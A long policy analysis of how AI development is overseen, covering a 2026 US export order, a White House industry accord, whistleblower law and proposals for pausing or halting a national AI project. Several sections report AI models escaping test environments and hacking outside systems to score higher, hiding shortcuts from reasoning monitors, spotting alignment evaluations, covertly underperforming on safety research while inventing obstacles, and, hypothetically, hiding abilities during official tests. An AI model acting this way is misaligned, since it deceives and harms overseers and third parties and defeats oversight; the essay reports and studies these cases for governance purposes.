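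*Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis by the Washington think tank IFP, urges Congress to require clarity about the mission's concrete goals. This is good advice because there is no agreed way to measure scientific productivity, and it is hard to tell when a program has missed a goal that can't be measured.

China's government also does more to spread AI than to build it. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for AI use across the economy, and a state fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) invests in the industry. State-backed laboratories train some models, but the best-known Chinese ones come from companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Unlike Washington, Beijing can keep a chatbot from the public, because a company must pass a security assessment and register its model before offering one in China. Much of the assessment concerns political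 content, so it mostly guards against problems other than technical errors.

Either country could have a secret project, but the enormous data centers and scarce specialists needed to train a frontier model would be hard to hide.

### Thirty days' notice and a nineteen-day shutdown

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It invites developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their ability to attack computer systems. The order expressly rules out compulsory licences. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that major developers could decline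 to take part and that the review might be too short to find the risks. It also describes a continuing shift in federal policy from safety, such as aligning models with human values, to security against attacks.

Ten days later the government acted much more forcefully. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the government told Anthropic to suspend access to the models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States", and that Anthropic shut both off for every customer to be sure of complying. DW reported that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government was worried about ways of bypassing the models' safety controls. Anthropic answered that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too.

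The government published neither the order nor its reasons. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the most likely legal basis is a 2018 export law that lets the Commerce Department write to a company privately, and the order's breadth is unprecedented. Commerce lifted the restrictions at the end of June. The shutdown lasted nineteen days, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), and OpenAI then limited its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners for two weeks.

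So the US government can stop a frontier model very quickly. But because its reasons were secret, outsiders could not judge whether the government had corrected an error or made one, and other developers could not learn what to fix. In August the White House also declined to publish its framework for reviewing models (Fortune, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked Trump to release it. De Mooy accepts that the tests may need to stay classified, but wants the government to publish the thresholds for review, set a time limit, explain each decision in writing and allow appeals.

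### The accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026 Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is Trump's preferred name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

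1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that somebody fixes the problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company acts on them.

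The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start".

A few days later Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). One of its aims is to prevent "overregulation", according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, according to Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work*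 (2026). That period ends around 12 February 2027. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers that will cover "model control and accountability" among other risks. It did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

On 3 December the White House announced dates for the accord's promises. Each company agreed to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for its controls by 31 December, and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. Each will also "aim" to have its board committee meet by the January date, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have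 no deadline for finishing their work. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) adds that the accord does not make clear what happens to a company that fails to comply.

Each company hires its own auditor, and an auditor who hopes to be rehired is not fully independent. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but laws and professional bodies restrain them, and the accord has no similar safeguards. The board committee should help somewhat, because it gives the auditor someone to report to besides the executives in charge of releases.

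### Employees who object in public

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. By the next day the letter had more than 1,200 signatories, including senior executives, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). The blogger thezvi emphasizes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories are asking for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now.

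Nobody could delay this letter the way General Groves held Szilard's petition until it was too late to matter. But the letter is weak evidence that AI company employees can safely oppose their superiors, because some of those superiors signed it and it did not ask any company to cancel anything.

More specific warnings may fare worse. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. It's hard to judge the executives without knowing how many mistaken warnings they also received.

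In November 2026, the Axios story *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had found unreleased models hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. People who talk to reporters are not a representative sample, so the story can't show how common these fears are. It also doesn't show that internal dissent is failing, since staff were evidently debating the question with each other.

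A California law in force since January 2026 protects some of these employees. It forbids frontier developers to retaliate against staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents and who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk under the law involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send anyone who reports through it monthly updates on their response. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal acts, but a researcher who thinks a model is dangerous may not be able to name a law the company has broken.

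Since August 2026, the European Union's general whistleblower rules have protected people who report violations of the AI Act, though it is less clear how much they help someone who works in San Francisco.

A bill in Congress would close part of the gap in American whistleblower protection. It would protect current and former employees who report a violation of law or a failure to respond to a substantial danger (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). Workers could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay (Legisletter, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). The bill would not require executives to act on a warning. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, backs the bill and describes existing protection as a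 patchwork of state laws written for other industries. The bill has had bipartisan sponsors since May 2025 but was still in committee in June 2026.

### A model that failed its tests

Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks.

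This is good evidence that a company in a race can act on an unwelcome result. In a simple model of two racing laboratories, both skip their tests, but OpenAI ran its tests and accepted the delay. The delay was short, however, since a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November. OpenAI also wrote the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, so it could have lowered the standard, an option Airbus did not have with the A380's wing. Outsiders are also more likely to hear about failed tests that a company acts on than about those it explains away.

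Government testing does not fill the gap. The classified benchmark created by the June order measures how well a model can attack computers, not whether it stays within its instructions. De Mooy writes that the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models, to stop publishing its assessments. Any tester also has to deal with models that recognize tests. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

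### Reporting to officials who can punish

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying the incident forced the company to pause its training.

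Anthropic then disclosed four incidents of its own between 30 July and 9 September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that Anthropic's staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The models broke into real systems, and one uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the models' behavior misaligned despite the configuration mistake, because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

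Anthropic's four disclosures don't show that it is less safe than a company with none, just as high error counts didn't show that Edmondson's hospital wards were badly run. To compare AI companies, an official would need some way to look for incidents the companies did not report.

In October the State Department said that an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force responded by telling companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behavior by their models. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action." Stan reports that Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defense, will build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches and other problems.

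Michael's department is a questionable choice to receive these reports. In February it designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their companies to resist the same pressure, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The FAA's first reporting scheme for pilots failed because the FAA could also punish them. AI companies have much less reason to report a near miss that no outsider would notice than a break-in, which the victim may discover first. Yet near misses are often the most useful warnings.

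California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the Commission.

### Who can stop a release

Under the accord, neither an internal safety team nor an outside auditor can halt anything. They can report a problem to the board committee, which then has to persuade or overrule the executives.

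Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the legal power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over the escaped agents as soon as this month. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, an exemption that might cover the tests in which those agents escaped.

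| Who | What they can stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A company's executives or board | Its own training and releases | Rivals can carry on |
| Safety staff and auditors under the accord | Nothing directly | They have to persuade the board |
| US Commerce Department | Access by foreign nationals, through export controls | It can keep the order and its reasons secret |
| European Commission | Sales in the EU | It may not be able to reach research and internal testing |
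| Chinese regulators | Public launch of a chatbot in China | They focus largely on political content |

The EU has published rules for using its power but has little record of using it against frontier models. The American export order worked immediately, but it was issued without published rules and was designed to control who uses a model rather than how carefully a company builds it. Neither government has a clearly established power to stop a dangerous training run, though Amodei proposed in November giving the US government one.

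The first weakness in the table may be the most serious. Suppose six companies each have an equally dangerous system, and each independently recognizes the danger 70% of the time. In 88% of cases, at least one company will release its system. The 70% is invented, and real companies would probably learn from each other's warnings. But OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra protected people only from that model, and the calculation illustrates how little one company's restraint can achieve when its rivals have similar models.

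### When the report comes from a model

AI systems now write much of the companies' code and do a growing share of their research, so supervisors increasingly learn about a piece of work from the system that did it. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers check this text for misbehavior, usually with the help of other models. The written reasoning serves as an internal reporting system, and two recent findings show how it can fail.

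In October 2026 Google described the first case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Developers train a model partly by scoring its attempts at tasks, which makes high-scoring behavior more common. In one training run, developers accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty by not taking shortcuts or by not writing about them, and both earn the same score. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, so a count of those alone would have suggested a great improvement.

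OpenAI published the second finding in November 2026, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Its staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. To measure this, they gave the model matched coding tasks, some presented as safety research and others as research on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capability version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. The company's monitoring systems mostly missed the behavior. A supervisor who saw only the 10% result would probably have concluded that the tasks were hard.

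The Google result closely resembles what happened to Soviet land surveyors and Chinese statisticians. Their superiors punished reports of problems instead of the problems themselves, and the reports improved even though conditions did not. The surveyors could foresee their punishment, but the penalty in Google's training run could change the model's behavior without any foresight, by making some kinds of text less likely. Google gives this result as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. For much the same reason, NASA keeps pilots' reports away from the officials who punish pilots.

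The comparison fits OpenAI's result less well. The drop in performance was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and many of the tasks included things like teaching other models to evade monitoring. OpenAI thinks it would arguably have been right for the model to openly refuse many of them. The model's behavior is more like that of an employee who disapproves of an assignment and quietly does it badly than that of an official who hides a poor harvest. Joseph Rotblat also had doubts about his work at Los Alamos, but he left, so his superiors knew they had lost him. OpenAI found that the gap grew during training but did not find the exact cause, so it is too early to say that punishment taught the model to hide its objections.

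Models are also easier to investigate than officials. A developer can give the same model the same task thousands of times, change one detail, and compare the results, which is how OpenAI measured the gap. Nobody could rerun the 1958 harvest in Shandong under a less frightening party secretary to see what difference it made. A developer can also go back to a copy of the model saved before a training mistake.

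Other differences make models harder to check. China's provincial statisticians may have kept the real figures in case Beijing asked for them, but a model has no such record that it is sure to produce once the penalty is gone. Copies of one model are also likely to share its faults, so if a company uses them to check each other's work, they may miss the same problems, as reviewers who defer to one boss do.

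## Proposals for protecting safety work in a national AI project

In 2024, the US-China commission named two steps for its proposed Manhattan Project for AI, but neither would give anyone the power to stop the work. Several writers have suggested who should have that power, some for a single government project and others for today's private companies.

### The case for one project

In *IV. The Project* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps under contracts like Boeing's with the Defense Department, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. The companies are still separate, though the government directs them much more than it did when he wrote.

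Aschenbrenner's best argument is that a private company probably can't keep China's intelligence services from stealing a trained model. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a study by the research organization RAND that found much the same. A model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. A developer's caution does little good if a less careful rival can run a stolen copy. But the protections Aschenbrenner has in mind include constant monitoring of researchers and "reduced freedom to leave". Leaving is often a dissenter's last resort, and these researchers might find it harder to quit than Joseph Rotblat did at Los Alamos.

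A single project would also end the race between American companies. Each company now sets its own limits on what a model may do before work must halt, and a strict company risks falling behind a lax one. Anthropic's 2024 safety policy let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a government project could apply the same pause thresholds to everyone. Aschenbrenner similarly argues that if America is a year ahead of China, it could use some of that year for safety work, but separate companies would have to agree on how much.

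Another question is who should be in charge. Aschenbrenner objects to giving a "random CEO" unilateral command of something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal, and he trusts courts, elections and constitutions more than the special boards that AI companies have invented. OpenAI's board, for example, dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back five days later. Public opinion has also been moving in this direction. Ackerman (2026) argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that oligarchs should not control what he considers a weapon of mass destruction.

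But replacing a chief executive with a president may still leave one person in charge. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares AI executives' power to release a model with the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. She notes that most Americans are uncomfortable with that authority and that some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree. Aschenbrenner himself isn't confident that a government project would be competent. In his account of the atomic bomb, an American committee spent months ignoring a British report that had concluded a bomb was inevitable.

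### The case against

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, would model a national AI program on Apollo rather than the Manhattan Project. Each cost about 0.4% of American economic output a year, or roughly $100 billion today. The Manhattan Project was secret, military and aimed at one weapon, whereas Apollo was public and civilian, and many industries used its technology. They think a secret project would concentrate power and make the public suspicious of AI, and could start a military race with China, which can build power plants and data centers very quickly. They want a national program to fund several technical approaches, which would protect it somewhat against everyone making the same mistake.

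Modeling a national AI project on Apollo would fix secrecy but not haste. President Kennedy had publicly promised a Moon landing before the end of the 1960s, and in January 1967 three astronauts died when fire broke out in their capsule during a ground test. The capsule was full of pure oxygen and its hatch opened inward, so they couldn't get out. Apollo's openness helped afterwards because Congress could question NASA in public. NASA flew no more crews until October 1968.

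Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, responded to the commission in 2024 by calling a race to AGI a suicide race. He argued that a system better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing AI, so it could improve itself before anyone had learned to control it. He objects to racing rather than to central control, and his argument applies just as much to six competing companies. If Tegmark is right, a single project might be the easiest kind to stop, provided its leaders wanted to.

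Some critics object to government control in general. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that every major technological revolution has produced demands for central management in the name of safety or security, and treats the current proposals as the latest example. That history is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show whether AI is more dangerous than earlier technologies.

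Earlier crash programs raise a more specific worry. In a single project, a researcher whose superiors ignore a warning has no competitor to take it to, and the official who sets the thresholds for pausing may also have promised the president a completion date.

### Races against rivals who weren't running

Fear of a rival is the usual reason for accepting these dangers, and Americans have twice been badly wrong about a rival. American scientists began work on the atomic bomb because they thought Germany was ahead. In June 1942 Germany's leaders decided against a full-scale bomb program, partly because a weapon could not be ready in time to affect the war. In the late 1950s American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred long-range missiles, perhaps as early as 1959. By 1961 it had found four, while the United States had about forty. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked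 on nuclear war plans in the belief that the Soviets were far ahead, later wrote that the new estimate demolished the basis of his work.

These cases don't prove that a race with China is imaginary. Governments can also underestimate a rival. American officials expected the Soviet Union to need about ten years to build a bomb, and it took four. The scientists of 1942 also could not have safely assumed that Germany had given up. The more useful criticism is that the Manhattan Project continued at full speed after its leaders had learned that Germany had no bomb.

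People building an AI system have reasons to slant the estimates of a rival's progress that they give their superiors. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants a separate division to track Chinese progress, so that staff who want more speed or money can't exaggerate the threat. As an example of misjudgment, she cites the alarm in January 2025 over R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Later analysis suggested that R1's performance was predictable from existing trends.

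### A design with several brakes

Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal is the most detailed. She proposes ways to make a centralized AI project safer if one happens, but takes no position on whether the government should centralize AI development.

Technical teams would have to report on a model's dangerous abilities at regular intervals, perhaps quarterly; whenever training grew by a set amount; and as soon as a model showed any ability on a prepared list. This growth would be measured in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more computation. At the time of the proposal, OpenAI's policy called for new tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. A model would trigger a report well before it became dangerous enough to trigger a pause. Urgent reports would go to the project's leaders,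 the auditors and the risk team at the same time, through a system modelled on CRITIC, so no manager could hold one back.

Less urgent disagreements would go to a panel of three experts from outside the dissenter's chain of command, who would have to resolve them. The dissenter could appeal, and could stay anonymous by having a representative argue the case. This is a good idea, though in a team of six people, colleagues may recognize the dissenter from the argument. She would also change the law to protect any employee or contractor who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. The present rule for contractors requires a "substantial and specific danger", which is very hard to demonstrate for a risk experts disagree about.

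Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately. The employee would contact one designated person, whose only task is to carry out the halt. Senior staff would take turns in this role, and whoever held it would have no contact with the model, in case the model had learned to talk people out of stopping it. Longer pauses would need more senior approval:

1. The employee halts the run through the designated contact.
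2. Within about an hour, the employee sends a written justification to the audit and risk teams.
3. If they find the concern credible, it goes to the board and a senior official within several more hours.
4. The board decides whether to resume.

The president could also order a halt through the same contact, a senior employee. The arrangement fails if that one person hesitates, so a second contact with equal authority would be an easy improvement.

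Even if no one raised an alarm, the project would need the board's permission to continue at each of four checkpoints: before the main training begins; after it ends, when developers start refining the model's behavior; before staff use the model for their own research; and before the model gets access to any further systems or data. Each time, the technical team would have to present a safety case, and a supermajority of the board would have to accept it.

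The calculation for reviewers in the models of reporting also shows the effect of a supermajority rule. Suppose the board has five members, each of whom approves a dangerous model 30% of the time and a safe one 80% of the time.

| Votes needed to proceed | Dangerous models approved | Safe models approved |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 16% | 94% |
| 4 of 5 | 3% | 74% |

Requiring a fourth vote stops about four-fifths of the dangerous models that a simple majority would let through, but it also sends back about a quarter of the safe ones. Hastings-Woodhouse would require the fourth vote for decisions that are hard to reverse and a simple majority for the rest. The calculation again assumes that members judge independently.

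Congress would create the board, and the board's decisions would be binding. Civilians would lead it, and its members would be experts in the risks of AI. The president would nominate them and the Senate would confirm them, much as they do for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. That precedent has been less reassuring since President Trump dismissed a commissioner in 2025. The board would judge only whether a step was technically safe and would leave strategy to others. This limits its power, but it also means officials could avoid its review by calling a release a strategic matter.

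Two more teams would work below the board. Auditors would check that staff followed the rules, and would also try to make the project's safety methods fail. A risk team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each checkpoint but have no say in whether to proceed, so that people who want a particular decision can't adjust the estimate to suit it. Before the Challenger accident, the NASA managers responsible for launching the shuttle estimated its risk to be far lower than most of the engineers did.

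Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can write a watertight safety case for very advanced models before training them. She concludes that a project following her rules would probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time. A government that founds a project to beat China seems unlikely to accept rules that are likely to stop it. A Congress that wanted these protections would do best to write them into the law that first funds the project, before anyone has announced a date.

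### Amodei's plan and its critics

Other proposals would leave the companies in private hands. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) called for outside evaluators to work permanently inside each company, as bank supervisors sometimes do in banks, with roughly the same access as employees. He also wanted democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and then to seek an agreement with China. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

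*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, turned this into five principles for a law. Companies would assess the risks of each frontier model when they start training it and when they start using it internally. Government agencies or licensed organizations would test it, and the government could block training, internal use or public release under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Evaluators would work inside the companies. The law would limit the speed at which AI could be used to build better AI. A qualified agency would hold back models whose abilities had outgrown their safety and security.

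The newest of these proposals is a speed limit. After training a much stronger model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build later ones, and a qualified agency could make the wait much longer. The wait would give evaluators some time to find any hidden flaw in the model before it influenced its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

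The wait would delay progress less than it seems to, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that Anthropic's six-week training delay would set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Both analyses use models from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they aren't independent, and Lifland stresses how uncertain the figures are. But all the estimated delays are far shorter than the year or two that Amodei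 hoped for. The better argument for the wait is that it guarantees evaluators some time with each model.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already questioned whether the industry should regulate itself, and pointed out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. The November plan partly addresses these concerns by giving the government the power to block training. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, notes that they named nobody to enforce these limits.

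Amodei would also keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed every safety law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees, though he considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate. Lawsuits let outsiders demand a company's internal records. A national project would probably lose much of this check, because the government is harder to sue, especially over secret work.

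Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) looked for limits that an auditor can measure. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, sets out four options. The government could order a temporary pause. It could make companies spend, for example, at least 70% of their computing power on serving customers and 25% on openly published safety research. It could allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to do AI research. Or it could cap risk, for example at a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, which is about 11% over a year. Lifland and colleagues think a cap on risk would be best in principle, but they admit that assessing risk is subjective, so an incompetent or malicious government could abuse the cap.

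In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) prefer audited reports of how companies use their computing power, with a 15% cap on research that makes AI more capable. They estimate that this would gain about a year. Computation is easier to audit than safety, but the Great Leap Forward's steel targets show the danger of choosing a measure because it is easy to count. A company could stay under the cap and still build something dangerous with a more efficient method. Amodei prefers thresholds based on what a model can do, partly because they reward a company for making its models safer.

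### Three days before the deadline

A hypothetical case shows how much these arrangements differ. A national project has publicly promised to release a model on 1 June. The project considered the model safe to release because it had failed nearly all of the twenty hacking tasks in the official test. On 29 May an engineer disguises the same tasks as routine computer maintenance, and the model solves fourteen. She needs about two weeks to find out whether the model recognized the official test and hid its ability, or whether her wording was just clearer.

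Under a single chain of command, the engineer tells her team leader what she has found. He reasonably asks her to rule out the wording before they tell anyone else, which takes a day. The head of testing has already certified the results, so he describes the problem to the project's director as an unexplained difference between two versions of a test. On 31 May the director has to choose between acting on that and keeping a promise the president made on television. Any of these managers can overrule the engineer by doing nothing, without behaving badly or writing anything down.

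With an internal board like the one Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, the engineer's right to halt training is little use because the model is already trained. But a public release would presumably count as giving the model wider access, so it needs a safety case and a supermajority of the board. The engineer's finding undermines the evidence in that safety case, so she sends it to the audit and risk teams. If they think it credible, the board receives it that evening. If the board had approved the release a week earlier, the project would need a rule that serious new evidence cancels an approval. Without that rule, she would have to persuade most of the board to reverse its decision, whereas two doubtful members out of five could have blocked the release at the original vote. The audit and risk teams can overrule her by dismissing the finding, and the president can overrule the board by replacing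 its members or declaring the release a strategic decision.

An outside agency might have its own inspectors in the building, a budget set by Congress for several years, and the legal power to license each release. The engineer can then speak to an inspector without going through her managers. The agency suspends the license, takes a copy of the model and repeats her test. The director can appeal but can't release the model in the meantime. A court could lift the suspension, the president could try to dismiss the head of the agency, and Congress could change the law. Arranging any of these within three days would be difficult, and hiding it would be harder unless the release was secret. But the agency's leaders may be timid, or its inspectors may not understand what she has found.

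| | Chain of command | Internal board | Outside agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hears about the finding | Whoever each manager decides to tell | Audit and risk teams, then the board | The agency's inspectors |
| If nobody decides by 1 June | The project releases the model | No release, if new evidence cancels approval | No release while the license is suspended |
| Who can overrule the engineer | Every manager above her | Audit and risk teams, the board, the president | The agency's head, a court, Congress, the president |
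| Record of the decision | Possibly none | Secret report and vote | Written order, probably public |

Nobody can settle the technical question in three days under any of these arrangements, so the result depends mostly on what happens by default. Under the chain of command, the engineer has to prove that the model is dangerous, as Thiokol's engineers had to prove that the booster would fail, whereas under the agency the director has to show that the model is safe.

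### False alarms, sabotage, leaks and rivals

If anyone can stop the work, people will often stop it by mistake. A project with 400 technical staff who each cause one false alarm every two years would have 200 false alarms a year. If each one stops training for an hour, the project loses about eight days a year. If senior staff extend one in ten of the pauses to two days, the total rises to about seven weeks, slightly more than the delay Anthropic chose for itself. If every alarm stopped the work for two days, the pauses would add up to 400 days a year and the project would never finish anything. The design therefore needs short first pauses, with more senior approval for longer ones.

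A foreign agent could also use the stop button to slow the project. Hastings-Woodhouse considers limiting staff to requesting a pause, which the audit or risk team would have to review quickly, but worries that there might not be enough time for a review if a model were escaping control. She would accept some risk of sabotage, because an agent acting alone could stop the work for only about an hour before having to justify it in writing. An agent would probably rather stay unnoticed and steal the model's weights.

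Leaks are a more serious objection, because every inspector and board member is another person who knows the secrets. Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy, learned a great deal from the open discussions at Los Alamos. A project can reduce the danger by letting reviewers test a model on the project's secure computers without copying the weights or seeing how staff trained it. But these restrictions will also make reviewers miss more problems, and some risk of spying seems worth accepting so that outsiders can find a fatal mistake. Silencing staff may also fail to keep secrets, since people who can't get an answer inside an organization sometimes take their concerns to a newspaper.

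The hardest objection to answer is that a rival gains time whenever the project stops. Lotz quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race between American companies that are rarely more than a few months apart. A single project would remove the domestic rivals but not the foreign ones. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests a conditional pause, in which a developer stops training, moves its staff to safety research and products, and resumes training if others don't follow. This limits what the developer can lose. Irving concedes that deciding whether others have followed means acting on ambiguous evidence, which companies seldom do.

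Lifland and colleagues add that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because Chinese companies train their models partly on the output of American models and would have less advanced secrets to steal. That seems right as long as China is behind, but it can't justify an indefinite American pause. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead, so he wants to pause soon and then seriously try to reach an agreement with China. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. They disagree mainly about how hard alignment is, and nobody has good evidence on that. Their disagreement hardly matters for the engineer's two-week investigation, because even a lead of a few months leaves enough time for it.

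### Where AI differs from rockets and crops

People don't agree on when an AI model is safe. Failures in the earlier programs were easier to identify, since everyone at Baikonur agreed that an exploding missile was a failure and anyone with a scale could have checked a Chinese harvest. American regulators expect the designer of a nuclear reactor to show that a large meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board to set similar limits for AI, but nobody has a reliable way to calculate whether a model meets them. Choosing the experts is also difficult, because most of the 111 AI specialists in a survey she cites had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk.

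The lack of a standard makes political pressure harder to detect. NASA's managers had to justify accepting damage that the shuttle's design did not allow, and investigators could later compare their decision with the design. If an AI project's director lowers an unpublished threshold, investigators may have nothing to compare the decision with. Lifland thinks disputed judgments about blocking a model are unavoidable for now, but would still rather the government make them than the companies.

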